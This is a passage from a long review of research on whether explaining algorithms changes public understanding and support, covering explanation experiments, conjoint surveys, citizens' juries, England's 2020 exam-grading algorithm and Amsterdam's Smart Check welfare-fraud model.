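A more recent experiment measured what people did after an explanation made them feel better informed. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also got a bar chart showing how five factors, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each estimate.

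The charts for the low estimates contained visible mistakes. One showed the final grade counting strongly against an applicant whose CV listed an above-average grade. The researchers expected the charts to help people notice such errors. People who got charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 versus 2.58 on a scale from 1 to 5), but they stayed closer to the wrong estimates than people without charts did. The charts made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate estimates.

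Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation may matter more than what it contains. This comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but they cite several other studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice. The charts changed how participants used the algorithm but did not raise their ratings of trust in it, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

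A warning about an explanation's limits can make the explanation seem less informative. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested ways to help people interpret AI explanations. Participants who got a note about the explanation's scope rated one type of explanation as less detailed than did those who got no note. Conversational guidance removed this drawback. Participants also found the guidance more useful than the note, but it did not make the explanations feel significantly easier to understand.

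### When an explanation contradicts expectations

People who receive an explanation already have some idea of how the system works. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied what happens to that idea. They used a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up scores for individual words, then displayed the result on a dial.

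In an experiment, 41 people each wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. About half saw only the dial. The others also saw each word light up in green, orange or red according to its score. Afterwards, people rated the program's accuracy, how positive they thought their writing was, and how positive the program had judged it to be. The gap between the last two ratings, on a seven-point scale, measured how far the program had violated their expectations.

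When there was no gap, people who saw the coloured words rated the program as less accurate than people who saw only the dial, by roughly one and a half points out of seven. When the gap was large, they rated it as more accurate. The effect changed direction at a gap of about one and a half points. (These figures are approximate because two rows of the published regression table appear to be swapped. The standard errors fit the results only if they are.)

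The participants' comments show how this happened. For people who agreed with the overall rating, the colours revealed mistakes they would not otherwise have noticed. One had written "I was not thrilled", and the program had counted "thrilled" as very positive. Another complained, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." People who disagreed with the rating could see that the program was at least doing something sensible. One said the program had got several words wrong but done a good job overall.

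*What Are You Hiding?* (2018), a shorter paper by the same researchers, reports on the same 41 people, so it does not independently confirm the result. The experiment has weaknesses besides its size. Seventeen people changed their writing to influence the dial, though this did not seem to affect their accuracy ratings. The researchers also measured the gap after people had seen the colours, which may have changed how people judged their writing or the program.

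If the result holds for public decisions, explanation would bring supporters' and opponents' views closer together. Residents who had assumed that a score was sensible would find flaws in it, while those who had assumed it was arbitrary would find some logic. Average support might not change. In the Austrian interviews, almost as many people moved to yes as to no, which is consistent with this, but there were too few interviews to confirm it. The result also may not apply to public decisions because writers know their own feelings, whereas residents have nothing similar to check a housing-benefit score against.

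Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether violated expectations explain why people trust inaccurate estimates less. Their results fit the mediation formula with violated expectations in the middle instead of understanding. Accurate estimates lowered participants' ratings of how unexpected the result was by 0.62 points, and each point of unexpectedness went with 0.72 points less trust:

0.44 = −0.01 + (−0.62) × (−0.72)

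Accuracy appears to affect trust almost entirely through expectations. But the researchers controlled only the accuracy of the estimates, so the link between expectations and trust has the same weakness as b in the housing-benefit example. Participants rated how expected a result was and how much they trusted the algorithm at the same point in the survey, just after scoring the applicant themselves. Someone who disliked the algorithm could have rated it poorly on both questions.

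The order of the links is also an assumption. Hunsicker and colleagues originally planned to put perceived competence between accuracy and trust, but while writing the paper they put violated expectations there instead because it made more theoretical sense. They disclose the change, and their reasoning is plausible, but the formula would have added up with either variable in that position.

They found no evidence that explanations made inaccurate estimates more surprising. This counts against the idea that transparency helps people catch mistakes. It conflicts less with Springer and Whittaker's finding that coloured words mostly reassured people who had already noticed a mistake. The charts may have reassured people in a similar way, which would explain why those people stayed closer to the wrong estimates.

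### Whether knowledgeable people approve more

The deficit model, by contrast, rests largely on comparisons between people who know more and people who know less. The hope that knowledge will lead to acceptance also exists for algorithms. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) starts from research suggesting that teaching people how algorithms work may reduce distrust.

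Research on attitudes to science in general weakly supports the deficit model. A meta-analysis by Allum and colleagues of 193 national surveys from 40 countries found that people who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science. The relationship was similar across cultures but varied more between fields of science. The surveys could not show that knowledge caused the attitudes, since interest in science could lead people both to learn about it and to approve of it.

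In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in most of their seven studies that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more receptive to AI. Most people they polled, and all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company, expected the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more.

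In one study, 1,006 people chosen to represent the American population took a 25-question test, then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to carry out five tasks, such as designing a business plan or making up a funny story. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for the AI on a seven-point scale, or about one point lower for ten more correct answers.

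Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who do not know how AI can write a funny story without a sense of humour are more impressed when it does. But by the researchers' own estimate, perceptions of AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 points, or about a tenth to a third of the effect, so most of the relationship in that study had some other cause.

In one study, people who knew less about AI were slightly more interested in using it, even though they thought it less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. An agency that teaches residents about AI could reduce both their fear of it and their interest in using it.

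In the last study, the relationship also depended on the kind of task. It held for tasks that people associate with distinctly human qualities, but reversed for tasks that need only qualities AI is thought to share, such as logic. For those tasks, people who knew more preferred AI more. A housing-benefit score is hard to classify because an agency could describe the same software as estimating the chance of an error in a form, which sounds like calculation, or as deciding whose honesty to question, which sounds like human judgement.

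Some of the evidence for the general claim has since weakened. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, and found that the overall relationship remained. It was strong for image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps, which most people had never used, but weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the only widely used tools of the five. The relationship for writing assistants was statistically significant with the adjustments that Tully and colleagues had originally used, but indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for age, income and several other traits.

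Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people with less AI knowledge had tried a wider range of unfamiliar products, which is narrower than concluding that they are more receptive to AI in general. The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies and does not test the explanation based on magic.

Careless answers might also produce part of the relationship. A person who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will also report using several tools that most people have never used. To guard against this, Tully and colleagues screened out inattentive people in several studies. In their study of students, 42% failed an attention check, and failing it was correlated with scores on the knowledge test, but excluding those students did not change the conclusion.

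These results need not conflict with the medical experiments, in which people who felt better informed were more willing to use AI, because knowing many facts about AI is different from feeling that one understands a particular diagnosis. The medical researchers also changed how well informed people felt, while the AI literacy studies compared people who already differed in their knowledge, and probably in much else. An agency cannot tell from either correlation what would happen if it explained its score to people who know little about AI.

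### The evidence for each link

Explanations can improve people's scores on tests of understanding, but they don't do so reliably. In the admissions experiment, the displays that taught people the most took five to seven minutes longer than the control group's list, and even then people got only about seven of twelve questions right. Few residents are likely to spend that long on an agency's website without being paid. Researchers who report that an explanation changed support therefore need to test whether anyone learned from it.

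The link from understanding to support is the weakest. None of these studies randomly assigned understanding and then asked whether an organisation should use the system. The closest evidence suggests a small effect on trust, or none. In the Austrian interviews, the people who switched to yes had answered fewer questions correctly than those who switched to no. Understanding could still have large effects in particular cases, since some facts may increase support and others reduce it.

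There is better evidence that explanations can influence people without teaching them much. The prospect of an explanation alone can make people feel informed and more willing to rely on an algorithm, and charts with visible mistakes can keep them closer to a wrong answer. It is unknown whether explanations also influence votes on deployment in this way.

An experiment could estimate b directly by changing how much people learn from the same explanation. The housing-benefit agency would give its twelve pages to everyone, and chance would decide which residents also got an hour with a tutor who went through the pages without offering an opinion. The others would spend an hour with the same tutor on recycling. Suppose that tutoring raised the pass rate from 60% to 85%. If b really were 20 points, support should rise by 5 points, from 56% to 61%:

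b = effect of tutoring on votes ÷ effect of tutoring on pass rate = 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20

If support stayed at 56%, b would be zero, even if test scores and votes were strongly correlated. The calculation assumes that tutoring affects votes only by improving understanding, so both groups need the same amount of friendly attention. The agency would need about 3,000 residents for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

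## Choice experiments and citizens' juries: what people weigh besides understanding

Residents can vote on the housing-benefit score without knowing how the formula works. They may care more about how often the score is right, who runs it, or whether a claimant can argue with an official before losing money. Researchers have tried to measure how much each of these matters by asking people to choose between them.

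### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, a method from marketing research, people judge proposals whose features a computer has filled in at random. The benefits agency might show a resident these two:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims the score finds | 60% | 75% |
| Claimants get reasons for a check | Yes | No |
| Claimants can speak to an official first | No | Yes |
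| Builder | The agency | A private company |

Suppose she prefers Proposal 1. She may want claimants to get reasons, or she may distrust private companies, and her answer alone doesn't show which. But the computer fills in each row separately, so proposals that include reasons are on average just as accurate as proposals that don't, and the agency is the builder just as often. After a few thousand answers, researchers can simply compare the two sets. If residents choose 54% of the proposals with reasons and 46% of those without, reasons raise a proposal's chances by 8 percentage points. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect:

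effect of a feature = share chosen with it − share chosen without it

Some experiments have people judge one proposal at a time, and the calculation is the same.

An average effect of 8 points from giving reasons might hide an effect of 14 points when claimants can also speak to an official who could act on their reply, and 2 points when they can't. It might also reflect a mild preference that everybody shares or a strong one among a minority.

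### Rights for the person being judged

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, ran an experiment with 1,213 American adults. Each person read five proposals to use an algorithm in a government programme and judged how acceptable, fair and efficient each one was. The proposals varied in nine features.

People found the proposals more acceptable when those affected would get notice, an explanation of the decision and the option of a hearing, and when a human was involved. An experiment with some 6,000 judgements can detect effects of about three percentage points, so some of these features may have only a small effect.

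The policy field mattered most when people judged whether a proposal was acceptable or fair, while accuracy mattered most when they judged whether it was efficient. An agency that asked residents only about efficiency would conclude that it should improve its algorithm. If it asked about acceptability, it might learn that residents objected mainly to using any algorithm for housing benefit, however good.

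These results support giving people explanations, but they don't show that explanations persuade anyone. Participants read that claimants would get an explanation, but didn't see one themselves. A resident may want claimants to get explanations so that claimants can challenge a bad system. The Austrian counsellor B3 presumably valued seeing the AMS algorithm's weights, but voted no because of them.

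### What transparency is worth in accuracy

People express high concern about transparency when researchers ask them directly. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), 73% of respondents were concerned that the public learns little about how government algorithms work, a larger share than for any other issue. But people who worry about secrecy can still accept it in exchange for something else.

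Two German experiments measured that trade-off. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* surveyed more than 3,000 people, with samples representative of the German population. Each person chose ten times between two algorithms, with the option of choosing neither. The first experiment was about software that predicts burglaries, and the second added software that predicts skin cancer.

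The algorithms differed in four ways. They cost each household 6, 12 or 18 euros a year. The people affected had no say in the design, gave their opinions, or had to consent to the algorithm's use. Either only the software company knew how the algorithm worked, the organisation using it also knew, or independent experts tested it thoroughly. The burglary software correctly predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries, which is realistic for such systems.

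The researchers estimated how many points each feature adds to an algorithm's overall appeal. One more burglary predicted per 100 was worth about 0.15 points. Letting the police know how the software worked was worth as much as 4.5 more burglaries, or about 0.68 points. The same kind of formula that the AMS algorithm used to calculate a job-seeker's chances turns the difference in points into a probability:

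chance of choosing B over A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B's points − A's points)))

Suppose algorithm A predicts 10 burglaries in 100 and the police understand it, while algorithm B predicts 15 and only the company understands it. B leads by 5 × 0.15 − 0.68 = 0.07 points, so about 52% of people who choose one of the two would choose B. If A predicted only 5 burglaries, about 69% would choose B.

People also preferred no algorithm to the weakest one. But they preferred even an opaque algorithm that predicted 10 burglaries, cost 6 euros and gave nobody a say over having none.

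The researchers concluded that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. Whether 4.5 points is small depends on the starting point, since predicting 9.5 burglaries in 100 instead of 5 is nearly double. When the algorithms found 85 to 95% of cases, people wanted a gain of more than 6 points to give up transparency. For skin cancer, that could mean missing 9 cancers in 100 instead of 15, and few people would call that gain small.

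The experiment also left out things that matter for a benefits score. People learned how many burglaries the software predicted but nothing about false alarms, even though an algorithm could predict every burglary by flagging every street. In the most transparent version, experts tested the software, but people valued this no more than letting the police understand it. None of the versions gave residents themselves an explanation.

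This helps to reconcile the German results with those of Haim and Yogev. The German participants gave up someone else's insight into the software, whereas the American participants valued features that would let a person find out about a decision and respond to it.

### Accuracy against interpretability

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked people about explanations both when providing them made the AI less accurate and when it did not. They published their seven studies, with 2,475 participants in total, shortly before ChatGPT's release, when few people had knowingly used AI much.

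In the early studies, people rated how important it was that an AI could be explained in non-technical terms, even if it performed accurately. Representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5 across a range of uses. An earlier American group gave a median rating of 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. People valued explanations more when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines.

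Describing the AI as more accurate hardly changed this. Nussberger and colleagues described systems that were right 60% to 90% of the time, and people rated explanations at 3.72 or higher on average, even for the most accurate system.

The researchers then gave people a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but wholly inaccurate one at the other. People leaned towards accuracy, and did so more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which they had rated explanations as most important.

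In both slider studies, people leaned only mildly towards accuracy, with the average answer about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. In the larger study, of 1,344 people, stakes and scarcity made very little difference. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because there is no point in explaining a system that is always wrong. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of fewer mistakes may have encouraged this preference.

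An agency may not face this trade-off, because simple formulas sometimes predict as well as complex ones. The AMS algorithm was simple enough for its builder to publish the weights. Officials can also exaggerate how complicated a system is. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case where administrators got Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple set of handwritten rules.

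People may not believe the accuracy figures that researchers give them. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)* reports that people want much the same kind of performance from humans and algorithms. They tended to prefer humans even when the stated performance was equal, because one group expected humans to do better in the real world. Another group expected the opposite and preferred algorithms. A resident who rejects a system described as accurate may therefore care about accuracy as much as anyone but doubt the figure.

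### Two citizens' juries

Survey participants make these choices in seconds, but in February 2019 two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester spent five days on the same trade-off. Britain's data protection regulator and a health research centre wanted to know whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

For the two citizens' juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), 451 people applied, mostly through a job website, and the organisers chose 18 for each jury. They matched the 36 jurors to the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and tried to match the jurors' comfort with full automation to the results of a national survey. Nobody with substantial knowledge of the subject could take part. Each juror received £500 and expenses.

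On the first two days, the jurors heard about AI and data protection law, then listened to one expert argue for performance and another for explanation, according to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run the juries. On the next two days, they considered four scenarios: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer a rehabilitation programme. For each, they watched a video of someone from the field, questioned a computer scientist, discussed the options in small groups and voted anonymously.

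They had three systems to choose from:

- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- **System B** was as accurate as an expert, and people could see which factors mattered but not how.
- **System C** was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Voted for A | Voted for B | Voted for C | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
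|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In health care, most jurors thought a correct answer mattered more than knowing the reasons for it. One said of a kidney match, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors also said that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis.

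Recruitment was different because jurors doubted there was one best person for a job, so greater accuracy had less value. An applicant could also use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors worried about biased data and the lasting effects of a wrong decision. Some doubted that software could judge at all whether someone would reoffend. Others thought the most accurate system would remedy bias among police officers.

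The juries agreed closely except on recruitment, where the Coventry jury gave System B 14 of its 18 votes and the Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems. In groups this small, one persuasive juror can make that much difference.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the same results as evidence of ambivalence. The kidney votes give this some support, because thirteen jurors called an explanation important in that scenario but only three voted for a system that provided any. At least ten therefore gave up something they had said they valued.

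The choice of witnesses may also have affected the contrast between fields. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after strokes. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or someone the police had charged. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation. The direction of any effect on the votes is unclear, because a rejected applicant might have made explanations seem even more important.

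A jury on the housing-benefit score would probably vote more like the criminal justice jurors than the health ones, because the score's data come from people's earlier suspicions and a claimant who knew the reason for a check could correct a mistake. But the British jurors could not vote to reject all three systems, so the juries are weaker evidence about support for deployment than the Austrian focus groups, whose members could vote no.

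The jurors also voted only after hearing the evidence on each scenario, so their votes can't show whether five days of learning changed their preferences. In a deliberative poll, organisers measure such changes by asking participants the same questions before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. A deliberative poll on a specific public system, with a comparison group that answered both times but did not attend, would provide much better evidence than a jury about how learning affects support.

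*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops later in 2019 that presented similar choices to 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They wanted the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and find a flexible way around the system, which the researchers call negotiability. The three systems presented to the juries left this out.

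An explanation could be frustrating without a chance to negotiate the decision. If Ines learns that two changes of address raised her score, she will want to tell someone that her landlord sold the building. A hearing lets her do that, which may be why Haim and Yogev's participants valued hearings alongside explanations.

### Who runs the system

Schiff, Schiff and colleagues varied the organisation using an algorithm in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*. In late 2021 and early 2022, they asked 4,198 Americans to imagine that a law enforcement agency was considering an AI tool. They randomly assigned whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, whether the tool would predict where crime was likely or look for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every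 version mentioned critics who warned of errors and threats to privacy.

The table shows how much higher people's ratings were for the sheriff than for the FBI, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Question | Sheriff compared with FBI |
|---|---|
| Trust in the agency to use the tool responsibly | +0.27 |
| Willingness to pay more tax for it | +0.14 |
| Willingness to share personal data to improve it | +0.12 |
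| Support for the plan | +0.07 |

The agency's identity affected trust almost four times as much as it affected support, and the difference in support was only borderline significant. Average support was slightly below the middle of the scale for both agencies, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI.

The local advantage also depended on politics. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. The tool's purpose made almost no difference on average, although Republicans favoured predicting crime over monitoring officers more than Democrats did.

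The admission about resources and expertise had no detectable effect. This is surprising, because an agency that can't run a tool properly is more likely to misuse it. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, the dependency warning that lowered trust described errors that nobody could explain, while the agency in Schiff and colleagues' study only said it hoped to have more resources in future. People may react to a story of failure but overlook a plain statement of the conditions that lead to failure. If so, an agency could disclose a serious weakness in its twelve pages without many residents noticing.

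Schiff and colleagues suggest that people who can't tell whether to trust an algorithm may rely on their trust in whoever uses it. Many people do seem undecided. In a survey of more than 2,100 Detroit residents in 2025, 41% were neutral or unsure about whether AI's benefits to society outweigh its risks, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (2026).

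Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, surveyed people in two quite different countries, the United Kingdom and Japan. There too, people who trusted their government more were consistently more willing to accept AI in its administration, while trust in other people in general mattered less. People who saw benefits in AI and felt capable with digital technology were also more supportive, and those who feared AI were less so. In both countries, people supported AI more for routine tasks than for complex or discretionary ones.

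These are correlations, and the influence could run in either direction. Wuttke and colleagues, for example, changed people's trust in government by describing how it used AI. The policing experiment avoids this problem by assigning the agency at random, but a sheriff and the FBI differ in power and distance as well as in public trust. A poorly regarded agency therefore can't be sure that improving its reputation would win support for a scoring system, though residents will probably read its explanation with that reputation in mind.

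### Getting the result one wanted

People may also judge a system by what it does for them. *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* describes an experiment in which some participants acted as selectors and others as workers hoping to be hired. The participants compared algorithms that differed mainly in whether they used traits workers had not chosen.

Selectors clearly preferred the more accurate algorithms and also judged them to be fairer. Workers who got the job hardly cared which algorithm had picked them, but those who missed out did. Workers who missed out were more positive about algorithms that used traits people don't choose if those traits were relevant to the task. Workers whose own traits counted against them were less positive than average about using those traits.

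Residents voting on the housing-benefit score are in a similar position. Those who pay for the benefit but don't claim it resemble the selectors, and may care mainly about whether the score finds errors. Tenants who have been evicted twice have more reason to care about which facts it uses. Both groups could understand the formula perfectly and still vote differently.

Neither the hiring experiment nor the refusal-letter experiments can show whether a good result outweighs a good explanation. The hiring experiment did not test explanations, and everyone in the refusal-letter experiments read about a refusal. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the result and the reasons. Suppose that refused claimants rate the process at 3 out of 7 without reasons and 4 with them, while successful claimants rate it at 5.5 either way. The result would then outweigh the explanation, since a refusal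 with good reasons would still score 1.5 points below an approval without any. Researchers who tested only refusals would correctly find that reasons add a point, but most claimants might be approved, and reasons would not change their ratings.

### Accepting a method without fully understanding it

In the Swiss city of Winterthur, a foundation invites a committee of residents chosen by lot to distribute money to local cultural projects. In 2025, the committee used an algorithm called Komitee Equal Shares to turn its votes into decisions. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, report that most members accepted the procedure as fair, although some had not fully understood it.

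The committee of 38 residents had about 380,000 Swiss francs and 121 proposals. Months earlier, the members had agreed on eight aims, such as helping newcomers to the cultural scene, and voted on how much each should count. They also voted on how much weight to give these shared aims versus their personal choices. Individual answers ranged from 20% to 80% for the shared aims, but the average was almost exactly half, so the committee split the budget equally between the two.

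On the morning of the decision, 36 members discussed the proposals in groups, one for each aim, and each group awarded points. In the afternoon, each member distributed 20 points individually. The algorithm then gave every member and every aim an imaginary bank account. It split half the budget equally among the members, about 5,300 francs each, and the other half among the aims by weight. Curiosity and learning, with a weight of 19%, received about 36,000 francs, while tradition and history, with 6%, received about 11,000.

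A project could get money only if its supporters had enough left in their accounts to pay for it. When the algorithm funded a project, it charged the supporters in proportion to their support, which left them with less to spend on others. A travelling puppet theatre that needed 14,893 francs had 37 points from 17 members and 26 from the groups, which were enough only when combined. Members could then look up a receipt showing who had paid for what.

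Forty-three projects received money. Of the 32 members who answered a survey afterwards, 22 were satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection and 8 were rather satisfied. But the organisers had announced the results hurriedly at the end of a long day, and several members wanted a better explanation. One found the voting results hard to follow. Another, P11, "didn't quite understand the method" but was glad that it had somehow taken everything into account. P1 noticed that some people had not realised smaller projects needed fewer points and had distributed their points rather arbitrarily.

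Yang and Scheurer did not test understanding, so nobody knows how many members were in P11's position. The 94% who were satisfied or rather satisfied were rating their chance to take part, not the algorithm.

The members' comments suggest several reasons why they accepted it. They had set the most important weights themselves, argued about the projects face to face and cast their own votes. P11 felt that a lot of thought had gone into the method, and two others said it was a relief not to be solely responsible for a fair result. P29, whose priorities were clearly in the minority, was still quite satisfied. P21, however, saw the funding of projects P21 had voted for as part of the proof that the process worked.

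The evaluation can't show which of these reasons mattered most, because no other committee used the same algorithm without them. The members had also volunteered and received 500 francs each, and Yang and Scheurer had both helped create the process they were evaluating.

Residents facing the housing-benefit score would have almost none of these advantages. The agency could let them help choose the factors and weights, which would make their situation more like the committee's. But the committee members were spending money on other people's projects, and none of them stood to lose their own income. The people most like Ines were the applicants whose 78 projects got no funding, and the survey did not include them.

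## What happened when real systems were disclosed

Almost everyone in the experiments was judging a system that would never affect them. But officials have also disclosed real systems that helped decide who got a university place in England, who was investigated over benefits in Amsterdam and who got a visa in Canada.

### England's exam-grading algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to arrange calculated grades and keep them in line with those of earlier years. The most contentious grades were for A levels, the exams students take at about 18, because universities use them to decide whom to admit.

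Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got and to rank the students in each subject. The estimates were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore chose a model that relied mainly on the rankings and on each school's past results. Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), an exam board's diagram of the method, sets out four steps:

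1. Take the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust them if this year's students did better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors had.
3. Lay the teachers' ranking over the adjusted results.
4. Read off each student's grade.

Suppose 20 students take chemistry at a school where 10% of past students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If this year's students have earlier results similar to those of past students, the school gets two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. Amira, whom her teachers ranked third, gets a B even if they expected an A. The student ranked first cannot get an A*, however good she is, because no past student at the school got one.

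Teachers' estimates counted for more in very small classes, where the statistics were unreliable, so grades there tended to be higher. This helped private schools in particular, as Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later acknowledged.

When Ofqual consulted on the aims of its method, 89% of respondents agreed with them. On 7 July a parliamentary committee urged Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that people could examine it, according to the website of Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee. Ofqual published the details in a report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day students got their A-level results. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reported that the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' assessments by at least one grade. After widespread public anger, the government announced on 17 August that students would receive their teachers'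 grades instead, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020).

In a written statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) admitted that the approach had failed to win public confidence even though it was "operating exactly as we had intended". Taylor wrote that students would not accept a lower grade based on teachers' rankings and statistical predictions. That describes the method accurately, so these students had not misunderstood it. A student could understand every step and still object that she never had the chance to sit the exam.

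Taylor told MPs that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the policy, according to the BBC's *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. This view suited Ofqual, since it implied that a better algorithm or a better explanation would have made little difference. In its official review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation agreed that the task was always going to be extremely difficult, but thought that more public discussion of the model's limits and of appeals might have helped.

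The review lists several reasons for the delay in publishing, including a shortage of time, a wish not to make students anxious, and concern that the details would influence the grades teachers submitted.

The 89% is weaker evidence of public support than it seems, because the respondents had chosen to take part in a consultation, they were endorsing aims rather than a finished model, and nobody yet had a grade to lose. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that where regulators had tested public acceptance, they had mostly asked about how grades were calculated, not how the process affected individuals. Taylor similarly concluded that people easily believe a policy is fair overall but quickly change their minds when it affects them.

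Several other things could explain the anger. Universities were deciding on places that same day, and the autumn exams Ofqual offered as a remedy came too late for many students. A more generous set of grades was also ready to use. Few people have reason to protest an algorithm that raises their grade, so some objections may have been to the result rather than the method.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used somewhat different models, but the outcome was the same. This suggests that the technical details mattered little. It is weaker evidence about the effect of explanation, because none of the four regulators published its full method in advance.

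### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam explained its system, before using it, to representatives of the people it would assess. A caseworker there reads each application for welfare benefits and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account of joint reporting by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

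The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. The algorithm calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used a type of model whose calculations people can inspect.

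In late 2021 the team presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, the team explained the algorithm's purpose and data, the factors it considered, the analysis of bias and the effect on caseworkers' jobs, and then answered questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

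The council argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. It also considered processing everyone's personal data this way disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on.

These meetings gave people far more opportunity to learn and ask questions than most experiments do. They did not persuade the council, but they gave it specific things to object to, such as the use of year of birth. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled, "We distrusted it from the start." But nobody took a vote beforehand, so how many members changed their minds is unknown.

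Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the plan because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Its members had reason for distrust. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, the year the council first heard about Smart Check. Some members might have rejected any fraud algorithm after that, however well the city explained it.

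The city's own tests soon found a problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

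Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. But among those flagged, the Dutch were more likely to have done nothing wrong, so someone could cite the same model as evidence of bias against either group. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

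The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, and most of the bias by nationality disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

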